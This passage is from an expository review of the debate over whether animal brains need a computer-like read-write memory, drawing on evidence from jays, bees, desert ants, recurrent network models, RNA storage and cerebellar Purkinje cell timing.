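| Worms stay fresh | Worms | Worms |

*Episodic memory in animals?* points out that association could explain memory for what is where, since a rat can learn to press one lever for water and another for food. The birds' sensitivity to time is therefore the important result. In a later experiment, the birds hid worms on one side of a tray 120 hours before or after hiding peanuts on the other side, so they couldn't use the tray's familiarity to decide where to search.

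Gallistel thinks that a jay works out the age of a cache by subtracting the remembered date of the cache from the present date. The birds' choices don't establish this, because if the memory of each cache faded at a steady rate, the memory's strength would indicate the cache's age without any date or subtraction.

There is better evidence for the claim that nobody can foresee which facts an animal will combine. *Why might animals remember?* describes jays that changed their minds about their caches after discovering that other food of the same kind had decayed at an unexpected rate. When a jay hid its food, it couldn't have stored the right decision about whether to come back for it, because it didn't yet know how fast that kind of food would decay. It must have remembered what it had hidden, and roughly how long ago, separately from whether the food was worth digging up. Jays can also learn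 to look for worms after a long delay but not a short one, so they aren't just following an inborn rule that old worms are bad.

### How bees allow for the sun

A honeybee that returns from a good source of food performs a dance on the vertical surface of the hive. The angle between its straight run and the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. But the sun moves, so the angle soon goes out of date. The compass direction of the food is

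γ = α + σ

where α is the compass direction of the sun and σ is the angle from the sun to the food. Suppose the sun is at 120° during the dance, and the dance indicates 40° clockwise from it. The food is then at 160°. If the sun has moved to 180° by the time another bee sets out, that bee should fly 20° anticlockwise from the sun. Copying the angle of the dance would take it 60° off course.

The biologist Karl von Frisch tested this by closing a hive for several hours after a dance. When he reopened it, the bees allowed for how far the sun had moved. They may have stored the angle from the dance and corrected it later, or they may have worked out the food's compass direction or map position during the dance. Gallistel argues that in either case they combined a remembered direction with the sun's present position.

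To do this, they had to know the sun's path, which varies with latitude and season. F. C. Dyer and J. A. Dickinson raised bees in an incubator and let them see the sun only in the late afternoon. These bees still treated it as due east all morning and due west from about noon. Bees evidently inherit a rough version of the sun's path, which experience then adjusts. The experiment shows that bees store information about the sun, but it is poor evidence that the brain needs a general-purpose memory. If evolution has prepared bees to combine the sun's path with the direction of food, a circuit built for that purpose might be enough.

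Randolf Menzel and his colleagues gave bees a less predictable problem. The bees had often visited one feeding site and knew about another only from watching a dance. On the test day, the first site had no food. After searching there, the bees flew directly to the second site if the two sites lay in similar enough directions from the hive. Neither their own flights nor the dance had given them this route, so they had to subtract the position of one site from that of the other. An inborn circuit could do the subtraction, but the bee would still need a way to supply it with newly learned positions.

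### Addresses or just lasting states?

The evidence from jays and bees supports the idea that values last and that later operations can retrieve them. It is less clear that the values need addresses. The tape in Turing's machine has no addresses, so the machine finds a symbol by moving along the tape one square at a time. It can still compute anything that a computer with addresses can, but addresses make the search faster. A jay that checked 30,000 records in turn, at a hundred records a second, would take five minutes.

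Networks can avoid this delay by searching all their memories at once. In *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021) model the jays' choices with a correlation matrix memory, which is a grid that links features of the trays to the value of the food. In a simplified version, a bird hides worms in a red square tray and peanuts in a blue round one. The memory adds 1 to the cells that link red and square to worms, and to those that link blue and round to peanuts. When the bird later sees a red square tray, worms score 2 and peanuts score 0. The cells have no addresses, because the tray's features determine which ones are read. But a red round tray, which the bird has never used, would score 1 for each food. Nagle and colleagues think such blending helps animals recognise imperfect matches, whereas Gallistel and King want a memory that keeps its contents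 separate.

Their network chose the right trays, but they hadn't yet modelled birds that learn something new about the food after hiding it. If the network stores the value of each tray, then when a bird learns that worms rot, the entry for every tray of worms has to change. A network with two memories in a row could solve this. The first would link trays to kinds of food, and the second would link kinds of food to their value. The pattern for worms, stored in the first memory, would serve as an address in the second, so changing the single entry there would change the value of every tray of worms.

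*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes a similar scheme, which links each key to a value by strengthening connections as Hebb proposed. Gallistel and King could reply that a key is just an address. That reply would make their conclusion more plausible, but it would also weaken their case that networks can't provide what the brain needs.

*A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) proposes a way to compute without moving symbols in and out of a read-write memory. The symbols stay in long-term memory, and only their temporary states change. On this approach, a jay could look for old worms by activating all its memories of worms and then suppressing the recent ones. The jay would still need a way to add a memory when it made a new cache.

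### How much can a recurrent network remember?

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine. Their method stores a string of binary digits in the activation of a single unit, q, which starts at 0.

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the digit 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | q = 0.25 |
| Add the digit 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | q = 0.8125 |
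| Read the latest digit | 4q − 2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Remove that digit | 4q − 3 | q = 0.25 |

After the last step the unit holds only the 0 again. Two of these units can serve as a tape, one for the digits to the left of the machine's position and the other for those to the right.

The proof shows that networks can have a read-write memory, but not that they can do without one, because the unit is itself a read-write memory.

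Storing digits in a single unit's activation also requires very high precision. If the unit holds ten digits, changing the oldest one alters its activation by only two millionths. With twenty digits, the difference is about two trillionths. A neuron that could control its activity to within 1% of its range could store about three digits this way, and removing a digit would multiply any error by four. With any fixed limit on precision, the network has a finite number of states, as a laptop does, so it needs more units to remember more.

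Even a single number is hard to store by circulating it through a loop of neurons. Gallistel and King imagine a loop that passes on 99% of a quantity each time round, ten times a second. After ten seconds, only 37% is left. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, defends networks by replying that this is a problem only for quantities that vary continuously. If each cell is either on or off, and fires fully whenever its input exceeds a threshold, it restores the signal on every pass, which makes the loop a digital memory.

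Gallistel also objects that loops must fire constantly, which uses too much energy to store large amounts of information for long periods. A jay would have to keep thousands of loops going for months. *Memory systems* distinguishes tasks that need only short-term maintenance from those that need long-term passive storage. Loops are a reasonable candidate for short-term maintenance but a poor one for long-term storage.

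### Does the memory have to be digital?

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Gallistel and King that many cognitive tasks require a read-write memory, but not that it has to be digital like a computer's. He rejects their claim that neuroscience cannot accommodate such a memory. Gallistel and King admit that circulating activity or connection strengths could provide one, and Piccinini finds their reasons for dismissing these options unconvincing.

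The criticism about digital memory seems right. A brain could store values as voltages or chemical concentrations, as long as later operations could find and replace them. Gallistel and King prefer symbols whose size grows only slowly with the number of values they can represent. Sixteen switches can distinguish 65,536 values, whereas a single voltage would have to be accurate to about one part in 65,536 to do the same. But animals may not need so many values. If an animal's estimates of time are typically off by a fifth, about 62 levels, each 20% higher than the last, would cover durations from one second to a day.

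Precision matters more when an animal keeps adding to the same total, as a desert ant does to track its position. A memory that lost 0.1% of its contents at each addition would retain 37% of the first step after a thousand more additions.

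## Can neural circuits do the desert ant's navigation without such a memory?

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* follows a winding path until it finds food, then runs almost straight back to its nest, even on a salt pan with no landmarks. Gallistel describes journeys of more than an hour and more than 1,200 metres. The ant gets home by keeping track of how far it has gone in each direction, which sailors call dead reckoning and biologists call path integration. Gallistel and King chose the ant's navigation as a test case because even a brain this small seems to need a running total that it can update at every step. Mole thinks ordinary neurons can keep such a running total.

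Researchers can show that an ant is following such a total by moving the ant. In *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, they picked ants up at a feeder, halfway home or just outside the nest, so that the ants had about 8, 4 or 0 metres left to run. When released on unfamiliar ground, the ants with further left to go ran further in what would have been the homeward direction. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* describes a test in which researchers moved ants 50 cm to one side of a feeder that was 125 cm from the nest. The ants first ran towards where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them, and turned towards the real nest only after about half a metre.

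### Adding up a journey

A leg of length d on compass heading θ takes the ant d sin θ to the east and d cos θ to the north. Suppose it walks three legs:

| Leg | East | North | Total east | Total north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m at 0° (north) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 m at 90° (east) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 m at 180° (south) | 0 | −10 | 30 | 40 |

The ant has walked 90 metres but is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres from its nest, on a heading of about 37°. Reversing both signs gives the way home, which is 30 metres west and 40 metres south, or 50 metres on a heading of 217°. If someone carries the ant 20 metres east before it sets off for home, it will run the same 50 metres and start searching 20 metres east of the nest.

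A real ant does this sum as it walks, counting its steps and using the sun as a compass. It can forget each step after adding it, but it must keep the two totals. Gallistel concludes that the ant's brain must contain a memory that doesn't decay.

### A sheet of neurons

In 1997 Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton published a network model of path integration. Gallistel and King treat it as typical of a large class of models. The model represents the animal's position as a place on a sheet of neurons. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest, so activity gathers in one small cluster, or bump. Signals about speed and heading move the bump across the sheet as the animal travels.

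Gallistel and King objected to the model's size. One sheet has 45,000 neurons, and connecting each of them to all the others takes about two billion connections. The model has seven large arrays like this, whereas an ant has only a few hundred thousand neurons. The objection is a little unfair to Samsonovich and McNaughton, who were modelling rats, but it does rule the model out for ants.

Because the bump could not move past the edge of the sheet, Samsonovich and McNaughton joined the opposite edges to make a torus, the shape of a doughnut. If an animal walked far enough in a straight line, the bump would return to where it started. Gallistel and King also objected to this shape, which they thought was an arbitrary fix. But Richard Gardner and his colleagues later found that the activity of grid cells, which help rats keep track of their position, has the form of a torus.

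Their most important complaint is that the loops leak. If each pass multiplies the circulating quantity by a gain of g, the loop holds gⁿ times the original amount after n passes. The loop described earlier has a gain of 0.99, so after 100 passes, which take ten seconds, it keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the original amount. A gain of 1.01 is no better, because the amount grows to 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times the original.

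The ant's 40 metres north would have become about 15 metres in the first case and 108 in the second. Pisokas (2023), in *On the path integration system of insects*, reports earlier calculations with a similar conclusion. For a loop of typical neurons to hold a quantity with a time constant of 20 seconds, its settings must stay within 0.025% of their ideal values. By the same ratio, a time constant of an hour would require settings accurate to about one part in 720,000, and real neurons vary far more than this.

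The arithmetic applies to circuits that store a quantity as the strength of their activity. In Samsonovich and McNaughton's model, the value depends on where the bump is, so weaker activity doesn't by itself change the value. But in networks like this, uneven connections make the bump slide towards certain places, and noise makes it wander. Pisokas compared the behaviour of real ants with that of simulated agents that used a bump as their memory, and concluded that the ants' memory doesn't work this way. Gallistel and King were therefore probably right to reject the model for ants, although the gain of the loops is not the main reason.

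### Mole's reply

Mole answered with a model that Ulysses Bernardet, Sergi Bermúdez i Badia and Paul Verschure had published in 2008. It has 36 heading neurons, 10° apart. Only the neuron for the ant's current heading fires, and it sends a signal to that heading's column of 100 memory cells. The signal is stronger when the ant walks faster. Each time it arrives, every cell in the column has a 5% chance of switching on, and cells that switch on stay on. The number of active cells in a column therefore records how far the ant has gone in that direction.

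This number is proportional to the distance, as Mole describes it, only while most of the cells are off. After n signals, a column has about 100(1 − 0.95ⁿ) active cells. The first signal switches on about five, but after ten signals about 40 are active, rather than the 50 that proportionality would give, and after twenty about 64 are active, rather than 100. Mole recognises that longer journeys would need larger columns.

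To find the way home, the model uses 36 output cells. Each is excited by columns for headings close to its own and inhibited by columns for opposite headings. The ideal connection strengths would follow a cosine, although Bernardet and his colleagues used a bell-shaped curve because they thought it more realistic. With ideal strengths and no saturation, the output cell for heading θ would receive this total after the three-leg journey:

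50 cos θ + 30 cos(θ − 90°) + 10 cos(θ − 180°)

This comes to 49.6 for the cell at 30°, 49.9 for the cell at 40° and 48.7 for the cell at 50°. The cell at 40° has the highest value, so the ant sets off in the opposite direction, at 220°, which is only 3° off course. No neuron has to calculate a cosine, because the connections already have the right strengths.

When Bernardet and his colleagues gave the model the paths of real ants, its errors were around 20°, about the same as the ants'. The model used 5,151 neurons and needed no torus because it had no map. But it found only the direction of the nest. Its memory cells also contain information about the distance, but the researchers didn't build a way to extract it.

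The model's weak point is its reliance on cells that stay on. Mole admits that neurons are known to keep firing for at most tens of seconds, while an ant may be out for tens of minutes. He suggests that the brain could copy the pattern of active and inactive cells into loops before too many cells switch off. These loops don't need a gain of exactly 1, because on-off cells restore the signal on every pass as long as the noise stays below their threshold.

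Pisokas's review of neural integrators supports this part of the reply. He thinks groups of on-off units are the most promising way to hold a total for a long time, because they tolerate noise and imprecise settings, though they lose some resolution. But he finds that no existing model can do everything an insect's memory does. The memory has to change with every step, last for hours, clear when the insect gets home and work again on the next trip. Mole didn't simulate his proposed combination of persistent cells and loops, and somebody would still have to explain how the brain copies thousands of on-off states within seconds.

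### The central complex

Insects probably do this sum in the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain. Recordings from fruit flies walking on a ball show a bump of activity there that turns as the fly turns, even in the dark. Drift in the bump is less of a problem for a compass than for a record of position, because the insect can correct the compass by looking at the sky.

*Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes a model that Thomas Stone and his colleagues based on the anatomy of this region in bees. It has compass neurons for eight directions, 45° apart, and memory neurons called CPU4 cells that accumulate a signal of the insect's speed. The compass neurons control how much of the signal each memory neuron receives. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* gives the rule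 for updating a memory neuron as

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + 0.0025(s − c − 0.1)

where m is the stored value, s is the input from the speed neurons and c is the inhibition from the compass neuron. After the three-leg journey, the eight directions would have these values, in metres and apart from a constant that they all share:

| 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
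| 40 | 49.5 | 30 | −7.1 | −40 | −49.5 | −30 | 7.1 |

The values form a wave. Its height is 50, the distance from the nest, and its peak is at 37°, the direction the ant has travelled overall. This is the same sum as before, using eight numbers instead of two.

The rule computes each new value from mₜ₋₁, so it works only if the circuit still holds the old value. Stone and his colleagues assumed that continuing activity in loops would preserve it. Their model explains how a real circuit could add up the movements in a journey, but it does not answer Gallistel and King's question about storage.

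More recent recordings show that the central complex can use a remembered direction. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) had fruit flies walk on a ball while a machine blew the smell of vinegar at them whenever they entered a virtual corridor. The flies kept leaving the corridor and coming back. After ten minutes, the researchers removed a slanting corridor while a fly was outside it. The flies kept walking in the direction that had previously taken them back, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres. A group of neurons in the central complex, called FC2 cells, signalled the direction back to the corridor while the flies were outside. But the flies seem to have remembered only a direction, so these recordings can't show how an ant stores a distance.

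### Cooling the memory

Enough cold stops an insect from moving and disrupts its neural activity. If the ant's totals exist only as activity circulating in loops, cooling should erase them. Pisokas, Rossler and colleagues tested this on Australian jack jumper ants in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory* (2022). They caught ants at a tree 11 metres from the nest, kept half of them at 0 °C for 30 minutes, let them recover and released them in an unfamiliar field.

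The nest should have been at 100°. Ants that had stayed warm headed for 97° on average and cooled ants for 105°, although the cooled ants' headings were more spread out. They also covered much less distance before they began to wander. Cooled ants released at the familiar tree went straight home, so the cold hadn't simply made them unable to walk or navigate. Desert ants in a similar experiment could also keep track of a new journey within minutes of recovering.

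Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, found that beetles also lost their memory of distance before their memory of direction. After ten minutes of cooling, the beetles set off in the right direction but stopped too soon. After an hour, they went off in all directions. Hempel de Ibarra compares the two studies in *Insect navigation*.

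The eight-number wave offers a simpler explanation of these results than the idea that insects store distance and direction separately. If every value falls by 85%, the height of the wave falls from 50 to 7.5, but its peak stays at 37°. When Pisokas and colleagues simulated different kinds of damage, a proportional loss of 80–85% produced paths closest to those of the cooled ants. A greater loss would leave a wave so small that noise could hide its peak, which may be what happened to the beetles after an hour.

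Pisokas and colleagues argue that circulating activity would have disappeared completely, whereas structural changes to synapses would have survived. They suggest a chemical process that neural activity starts. One candidate involves CaMKII, a protein that calcium can activate quickly and that can then keep itself active for hours.

This is good evidence against a memory that consists only of activity, but neither team recorded from neurons during the cooling. If about one in seven of Mole's on-off loops had kept going, every column would have lost about 85% of its active cells, and the ants might have behaved the same way. It is less clear how loops could explain how long the memory normally lasts. Hempel de Ibarra notes that when ants are merely prevented from going home, they lose their stored vector over hours and days, again forgetting the distance faster than the direction.

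This slow forgetting also means that Gallistel is too strict when he says the store can't leak. Suppose that, by the end of the three-leg journey, the ant has lost 10% of the first leg and nothing from the other two. Its totals are then 30 metres east and 35 metres north, so its heading is off by less than 4°. An ant can tolerate a leak that is slow compared with the journey.

### Keeping a vector for the next trip

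*No Need for a Cognitive Map* suggests that when an ant or bee reaches a good source of food, it stores a copy of its running total so that it can return. On the next trip, it subtracts its new total from the stored one to find how far it still has to go. If the food is 30 metres east and 40 metres north, an ant that has gone 10 metres east has 20 metres east and 40 metres north left. The copy needs a second memory, because the first starts again from zero.

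*Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of such copying in bumblebees. The bees walked to a feeder in the middle of a featureless arena, with polarised light from above as their compass. After three days, the researchers rotated the light by 90°, so that the route home given by a bee's walk to the feeder was at right angles to the one it remembered from training. At first the bees searched mostly where their training would have led them, but over ten trials they shifted towards the real hive.

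The bees could have been learning to rely on each day's walk or could have stored a new vector. To find out which, Patel and colleagues waited until a bee had headed home correctly on two trials in a row, then carried it from the hive entrance to the feeder so that it had no running total from a walk to follow. The 13 bees tested this way still ran mostly along the line to the hive. They also searched some of the time where the old vector pointed, so they seem to have stored a new vector and kept the old one.

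Nobody knows exactly how the brain makes these copies. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* that a few hypothetical additions to Stone's circuit would let it store vectors, recall them and take shortcuts between feeders. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* identifies cells that could do part of this. Each side of the brain has 15 to 20 of them, or about two for every column of memory neurons, and they also reach areas that receive output from the mushroom body, a centre for learning. If these cells store and retrieve vectors, each should connect to a particular column. A complete wiring diagram could test this, and Gillet (2026) has been working towards one in *Building a connectome of the insect brain's navigational center*.

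### Is this a read-write memory?

The ant's running total meets the basic definition because each step changes the stored value and later computations use it. The ant uses the total for more than steering. A desert ant finds its nest entrance by following a plume of carbon dioxide, but *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden, 2026) reports that it ignores such plumes while its total places it far from home. This keeps it out of other colonies' nests. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, ants also become more aggressive when they judge themselves to be near home.

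Mole accepts much of this. He says that the persistent cells give Bernardet's network "something like a memory stack", and that this partly vindicates Gallistel and King. But he disagrees with their claim that such a memory needs a mechanism neuroscientists haven't yet found.

But the ant's memory is much more specialised than the one Gallistel and King have in mind. Fixed connections determine what each cell stores and which circuits use it, so the running total needs no addresses. The bumblebees are better evidence for a more flexible memory, because they stored at least two vectors and could use either. Even so, a familiar place could retrieve the right vector as a key retrieves a value, and a circuit that can store several vectors might be unable to store anything else.

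The compass, the addition and the steering all use familiar properties of neurons. Nobody yet knows how the total lasts for hours. Pisokas leaves open the possibility of an undiscovered kind of memory specialised for navigation, though the candidates he favours, such as CaMKII, are already well known. If CaMKII did preserve the total, Gallistel would be right that the ant's memory depends on molecules. But the proposed molecular changes would work by altering how strongly synapses respond, a kind of change connectionists already rely on.

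## Could memories be stored in molecules inside neurons?

Gallistel thinks the brain stores numbers in molecules inside its neurons, perhaps in strings like RNA, which is a more radical proposal than a protein that adjusts synapses. His argument starts from what he calls the coding question: if learning changes synapses, by what rule does a change in synapses stand for a number? An animal that remembers an interval of 300 milliseconds must differ physically from one that remembers 200, and later computations must be able to recover the number from that difference.

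In *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain* (Nautilus, 2015), Gallistel describes asking about 20 leading neuroscientists at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology workshop how synapses could store a number. They had just heard a talk about writing numbers into DNA and had no trouble with that idea. But by his account, several became angry or changed the subject when he asked about synapses, and one replied, "What's a number?"

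Synapses could store a number in at least two ways. A row of 21 synapses, each either weak or strong, could represent it in binary, as the switches in a register do, or the strength of one synapse could be proportional to it. Nobody has shown that brains use such a code, or how they would set and read it, but the same is true of the molecular code that Gallistel proposes.

Neuroscientists often say that a pattern of firing encodes a fact, but Gallistel argues that the firing only expresses a memory, as a phone's screen shows what is in the phone's memory. He also thinks that giving each number its own neuron would be very wasteful, like a telegraph code with one click for A, two for B and 26 for Z. Efficient codes, such as the alphabet and the genetic code, combine a few elements in many ways.

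### Checking the arithmetic for RNA

RNA is a string of four kinds of nucleotide, so each nucleotide can hold two bits. Gallistel uses the desert ant to show what such strings could store. An ant that covers a kilometre in one-millimetre paces has to update its position a million times. Its position consists of two totals, so he counts two million different numbers. Representing that many numbers takes 21 bits (2²¹ = 2,097,152), which fit in 11 nucleotides.

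Cells add 10 to 100 nucleotides a second to a growing string, and Gallistel estimates that each addition uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. He concludes that an ant could build its strings as it runs, using fewer than 100 ATP molecules in an hour. A single nerve impulse and the chemical signal it releases use about 100 million ATP molecules.

Speed is a problem. An ant that takes a million paces in an hour takes 278 a second, but a string of 11 nucleotides takes between 0.11 and 1.1 seconds to make, and the ant would take 31 to 306 paces in that time. Editing the old string would need fewer changes, because adding 1 usually alters only the last digit. In base four, an average of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 digits change at each step, which is still about 370 changes a second if the total grows by one with every pace. The ant could write a new string just once every 31 paces, or about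 3 centimetres, and not get lost, but it would then need some faster memory to add up the paces in between.

The energy needed depends on how often the ant writes new strings:

| New pair of strings | Strings in an hour | ATPs |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 2 | 22 |
| Every 31 paces | about 65,000 | about 710,000 |
| Every pace | 2,000,000 | 22,000,000 |

Gallistel's figure of under 100 ATPs therefore allows for only a few pairs of strings. Even a new pair at every pace would use less than a quarter of the ATP that one nerve impulse uses, so he is right that the strings take little energy. But that makes little difference to the ant, because signalling each pace to the cell with a single impulse would use 100 trillion ATPs in an hour, whatever kind of memory stored the total.

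A better argument for keeping old memories in molecules is that it would take less energy. Fitch notes that synapses need a constant and relatively high supply of energy to maintain their state, while nucleic acids last a long time and need little energy.

Gallistel also points out that molecules take up much less space than synapses. That may matter to an ant, but people don't seem to be short of storage. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) cites an estimate that human synapses could hold about 50 terabytes. The researchers who made that estimate think people process information at 10 bits a second, which adds up to less than 4 gigabytes over a hundred years. Other neuroscientists think that rate is too low, but the true rate would have to be more than 10,000 times higher to fill the synapses in a lifetime.

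### A neuron that learns an interval

Gallistel's best evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone and, a fixed fraction of a second later, blows a puff of air at an animal's eye. After enough pairings, the animal closes its eye just before the puff is due. The learned blink depends on Purkinje cells, very large neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. They usually fire 40 to 80 times a second, which holds back the blink, and a pause in their firing releases it. A Purkinje cell receives signals about the tone through some 200,000 parallel fibres, which come from tiny neurons called granule cells, and signals about the puff through a single climbing fibre.

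Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and their colleagues at Lund University studied these cells in ferrets whose forebrains they had disconnected. They replaced the tone with electrical pulses to the parallel fibres, and the puff with two short bursts of pulses to the climbing fibre. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause, and the timing of the pause matched the interval between the two signals. The pulses to the parallel fibres were evenly spaced, so their pattern didn't indicate when the bursts would come. For some cells, these pulses lasted 800 milliseconds, although the bursts came after 200. These cells resumed firing at about the time the bursts were due, long before the pulses stopped.

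The researchers then changed the pulses in trials without the bursts. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* (Ricci, Kim and Johansson, 2023) reports that trains lasting from 17.5 to 800 milliseconds, at 100 to 400 pulses a second, produced the same pause. The first few pulses seem to start a process that runs by itself.

Neighbouring neurons that inhibit the Purkinje cell could have been timing the pause. The Lund group tested this with gabazine, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA. The dose was high enough to block the strong inhibition that normally follows stimulation of nearby parallel fibres, but the learned pause survived. Blocking a receptor called mGluR7 did stop the pause. Parallel fibres excite the Purkinje cell mainly through receptors that open channels in its membrane directly, but blocking those receptors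 did not stop the pause. mGluR7 instead starts a series of chemical reactions inside the cell, so it could be the trigger for an internal timer.

In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues looked at the pauses one trial at a time instead of averaging them. They analysed 106 cells from 54 ferrets that had received pulses to a forepaw, and 22 cells that had received them through the parallel fibres. The training intervals ranged from 150 to 450 milliseconds. A pause was usually a single long gap between two impulses, and the cell didn't slow down before it. With longer training intervals, the pauses began later, ended later and varied more, in proportion to the interval. The errors in animals' estimates of time also grow in proportion to the interval.

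The start and end of the pause varied independently. If the start had set off a timer for the end, a pause that began late would also have ended late. Gallistel and his colleagues conclude that the cell reads its stored interval twice, once to time the start and once to time the end.

They also report that four of ten cells seemed to pause from the second trial onwards, as if a single experience had been enough to record the interval. This is weaker evidence, because some of the animals may have had a few pairings before the recordings began, and non-human animals need at least about ten pairings before they blink at the right time.

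### Could granule cells do the timing?

Most models place the timing in the granule cells, which work like the staggered internal signals in one version of temporal-difference learning. Suppose different granule cells are most active 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds after a tone begins. If the puff comes at 300 milliseconds, the climbing fibre weakens the synapses that are active at that moment. The next time the tone sounds, the Purkinje cell gets less excitation at about 300 milliseconds, so inhibition outweighs excitation and the cell pauses its firing.

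Gallistel and colleagues say that a synapse in such a model doesn't encode anything. But anyone who knew the granule cells' delays could work out the interval from which synapses were weak, so the pattern of weak synapses does encode it. This code needs different granule cells for different intervals and would be awkward for arithmetic, which a blink doesn't require.

Hajnal, Levenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, defend a version of this view. They describe how inhibition from neighbouring Golgi cells and differences between synapses could spread the granule cells' responses over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Another kind of neuron, the unipolar brush cell, could extend the responses to seconds. They also accept that timing could happen inside the Purkinje cell.

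There is some direct evidence that granule cells keep time. In *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network* (Prat, Petrucco and colleagues, 2024), zebrafish larvae saw flashes of light lasting 3, 7 or 21 seconds. Some granule cells stayed active throughout a flash, while others gradually became more active, so their combined activity could indicate how long the light had been on. But the researchers imaged the cells only every quarter of a second, too slowly to show whether granule cells could time a blink 200 milliseconds after a tone.

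The Lund experiments are hard to explain this way because the electrodes sent the same train of pulses along all the stimulated fibres at once, so there should have been no range of delays to select from. Some colleagues suggested that impulses might also have travelled backwards along the fibres and set off a delayed pattern in other granule cells. Gallistel and colleagues reply that the only known route leads to Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells instead of exciting them. This is a good reply, but it only rules out the known circuits and doesn't identify the timer. Even if a Purkinje cell can time a pause alone, granule cells may do some of the timing in an ordinary animal.

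### What other laboratories have confirmed

*Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (Gornov, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 animal studies and found that the pause itself is reliable. Whenever researchers recorded from the right part of the cerebellum and confirmed that signals about the puff reached the cells, the cells developed a well-timed pause. Laboratories other than the one in Lund have also seen such pauses.

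The claim that the cell stores the interval internally has much less support. It depends on a few technically difficult experiments with parallel fibres and drugs, mostly from the Lund group. Gornov and colleagues, two of whom worked on the ferret experiments, warn that evidence in this field is concentrated in a few laboratories and species, and call for direct replication. Only three of the 74 studies both interfered with Purkinje cells or their inputs and recorded the cells' activity. All the genetic studies used mice, while the recording studies most often used ferrets.

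They also caution against treating several cells from one animal as independent observations, a concern that could apply to the 106 cells from 54 ferrets. They conclude that it is still unclear whether Purkinje cells store the memory, time the response, control whether it appears, or do some combination of these.

### A timer without a string

A Purkinje cell could store an interval internally without writing it as a string. Majoral, Zemmar and Vicente (2020), in *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell*, simulated a timer made of ordinary signalling molecules:

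1. Pulses from the parallel fibres release calcium inside the cell. A few milliseconds of input are enough, so it makes no difference how long the pulses last.
2. The calcium builds up and eventually activates a protein that helps to stop the cell firing.
3. If the climbing fibre fires while calcium is present, an enzyme makes the cell release more calcium next time, so the protein becomes active sooner.
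4. Once the protein becomes active just before the climbing fibre fires, it blocks further speeding up.

With an interval of 150 milliseconds, the protein was about a second late after the first pairing, but slightly early after 11. The model could learn intervals of up to a second within 70 pairings. It stores the interval as a chemical setting that determines how quickly the timer runs. This is a code, because each setting corresponds to an interval, but the code has no digits. Such a timer would also naturally make errors in proportion to the interval, since running 10% slow adds 10% to any duration.

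A single timer of this kind can't explain why a Purkinje cell trained on two intervals pauses twice. Majoral and colleagues suggest that different synapses on the cell, each with its own chemistry, could learn different intervals. But a memory made of many small timers beside synapses is quite close to the synaptic memory that Gallistel rejects.

Ricci and colleagues proposed a more abstract model that keeps writing, storage and reading separate. The first signal releases a batch of "recorder units", which change steadily with time. The second signal freezes them, and the cell adds them to an archive. When the first signal comes again, the cell samples the archive, and each unit inhibits firing at the time it recorded. In a simulation with a 200-millisecond interval, the first proper pause came on trial 124. The model can store two intervals at once and reproduces the Lund results, but nobody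 knows what the recorder units are.

It does make predictions that would be easy to test. If two trains of pulses, separated by a silence, come before the burst, the cell should learn the longer of the two possible intervals. If two bursts follow a single train, the cell should learn the shorter one.

### RNA computers and chromatin

Gallistel cites a more ambitious proposal, Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's *A theory of universal computation through RNA* (2020). It describes how enzymes that cut and rejoin RNA could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The method uses combinatory logic, which computes by repeatedly rewriting a string of symbols. For example, one rule replaces Kxy with x. An enzyme could do this by recognising a marker for K, cutting out y and joining the rest. Cells could therefore compute with RNA in principle, but nobody has found a neuron that does.

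Fitch is sympathetic to much of Gallistel's criticism of synapses, but objects that there is no known way to translate a pattern of synaptic strengths into a sequence of nucleotides. He prefers to look for memory in structures that neurons are known to have, such as their branching shape and the chemical marks that control their genes. Gallistel could answer that a Purkinje cell doesn't need to translate synaptic strengths, because it could record the interval directly from incoming signals. The cell would still need machinery to write the interval into a molecule.

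Chromatin, the combination of DNA and proteins in a cell's nucleus, is another candidate. Marks on chromatin affect which genes a cell uses, and they help skin cells remain skin cells for decades. In *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory*, Delamare, Wagle and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 neurons whose connections strengthened when they fired together and otherwise decayed. Without marks on the chromatin, the memory faded after the network had recalled it a few times. The researchers then gave each neuron that took part in learning a lasting mark. This made the neuron more excitable and quicker to learn whenever it was active again, so the connections lasted longer.

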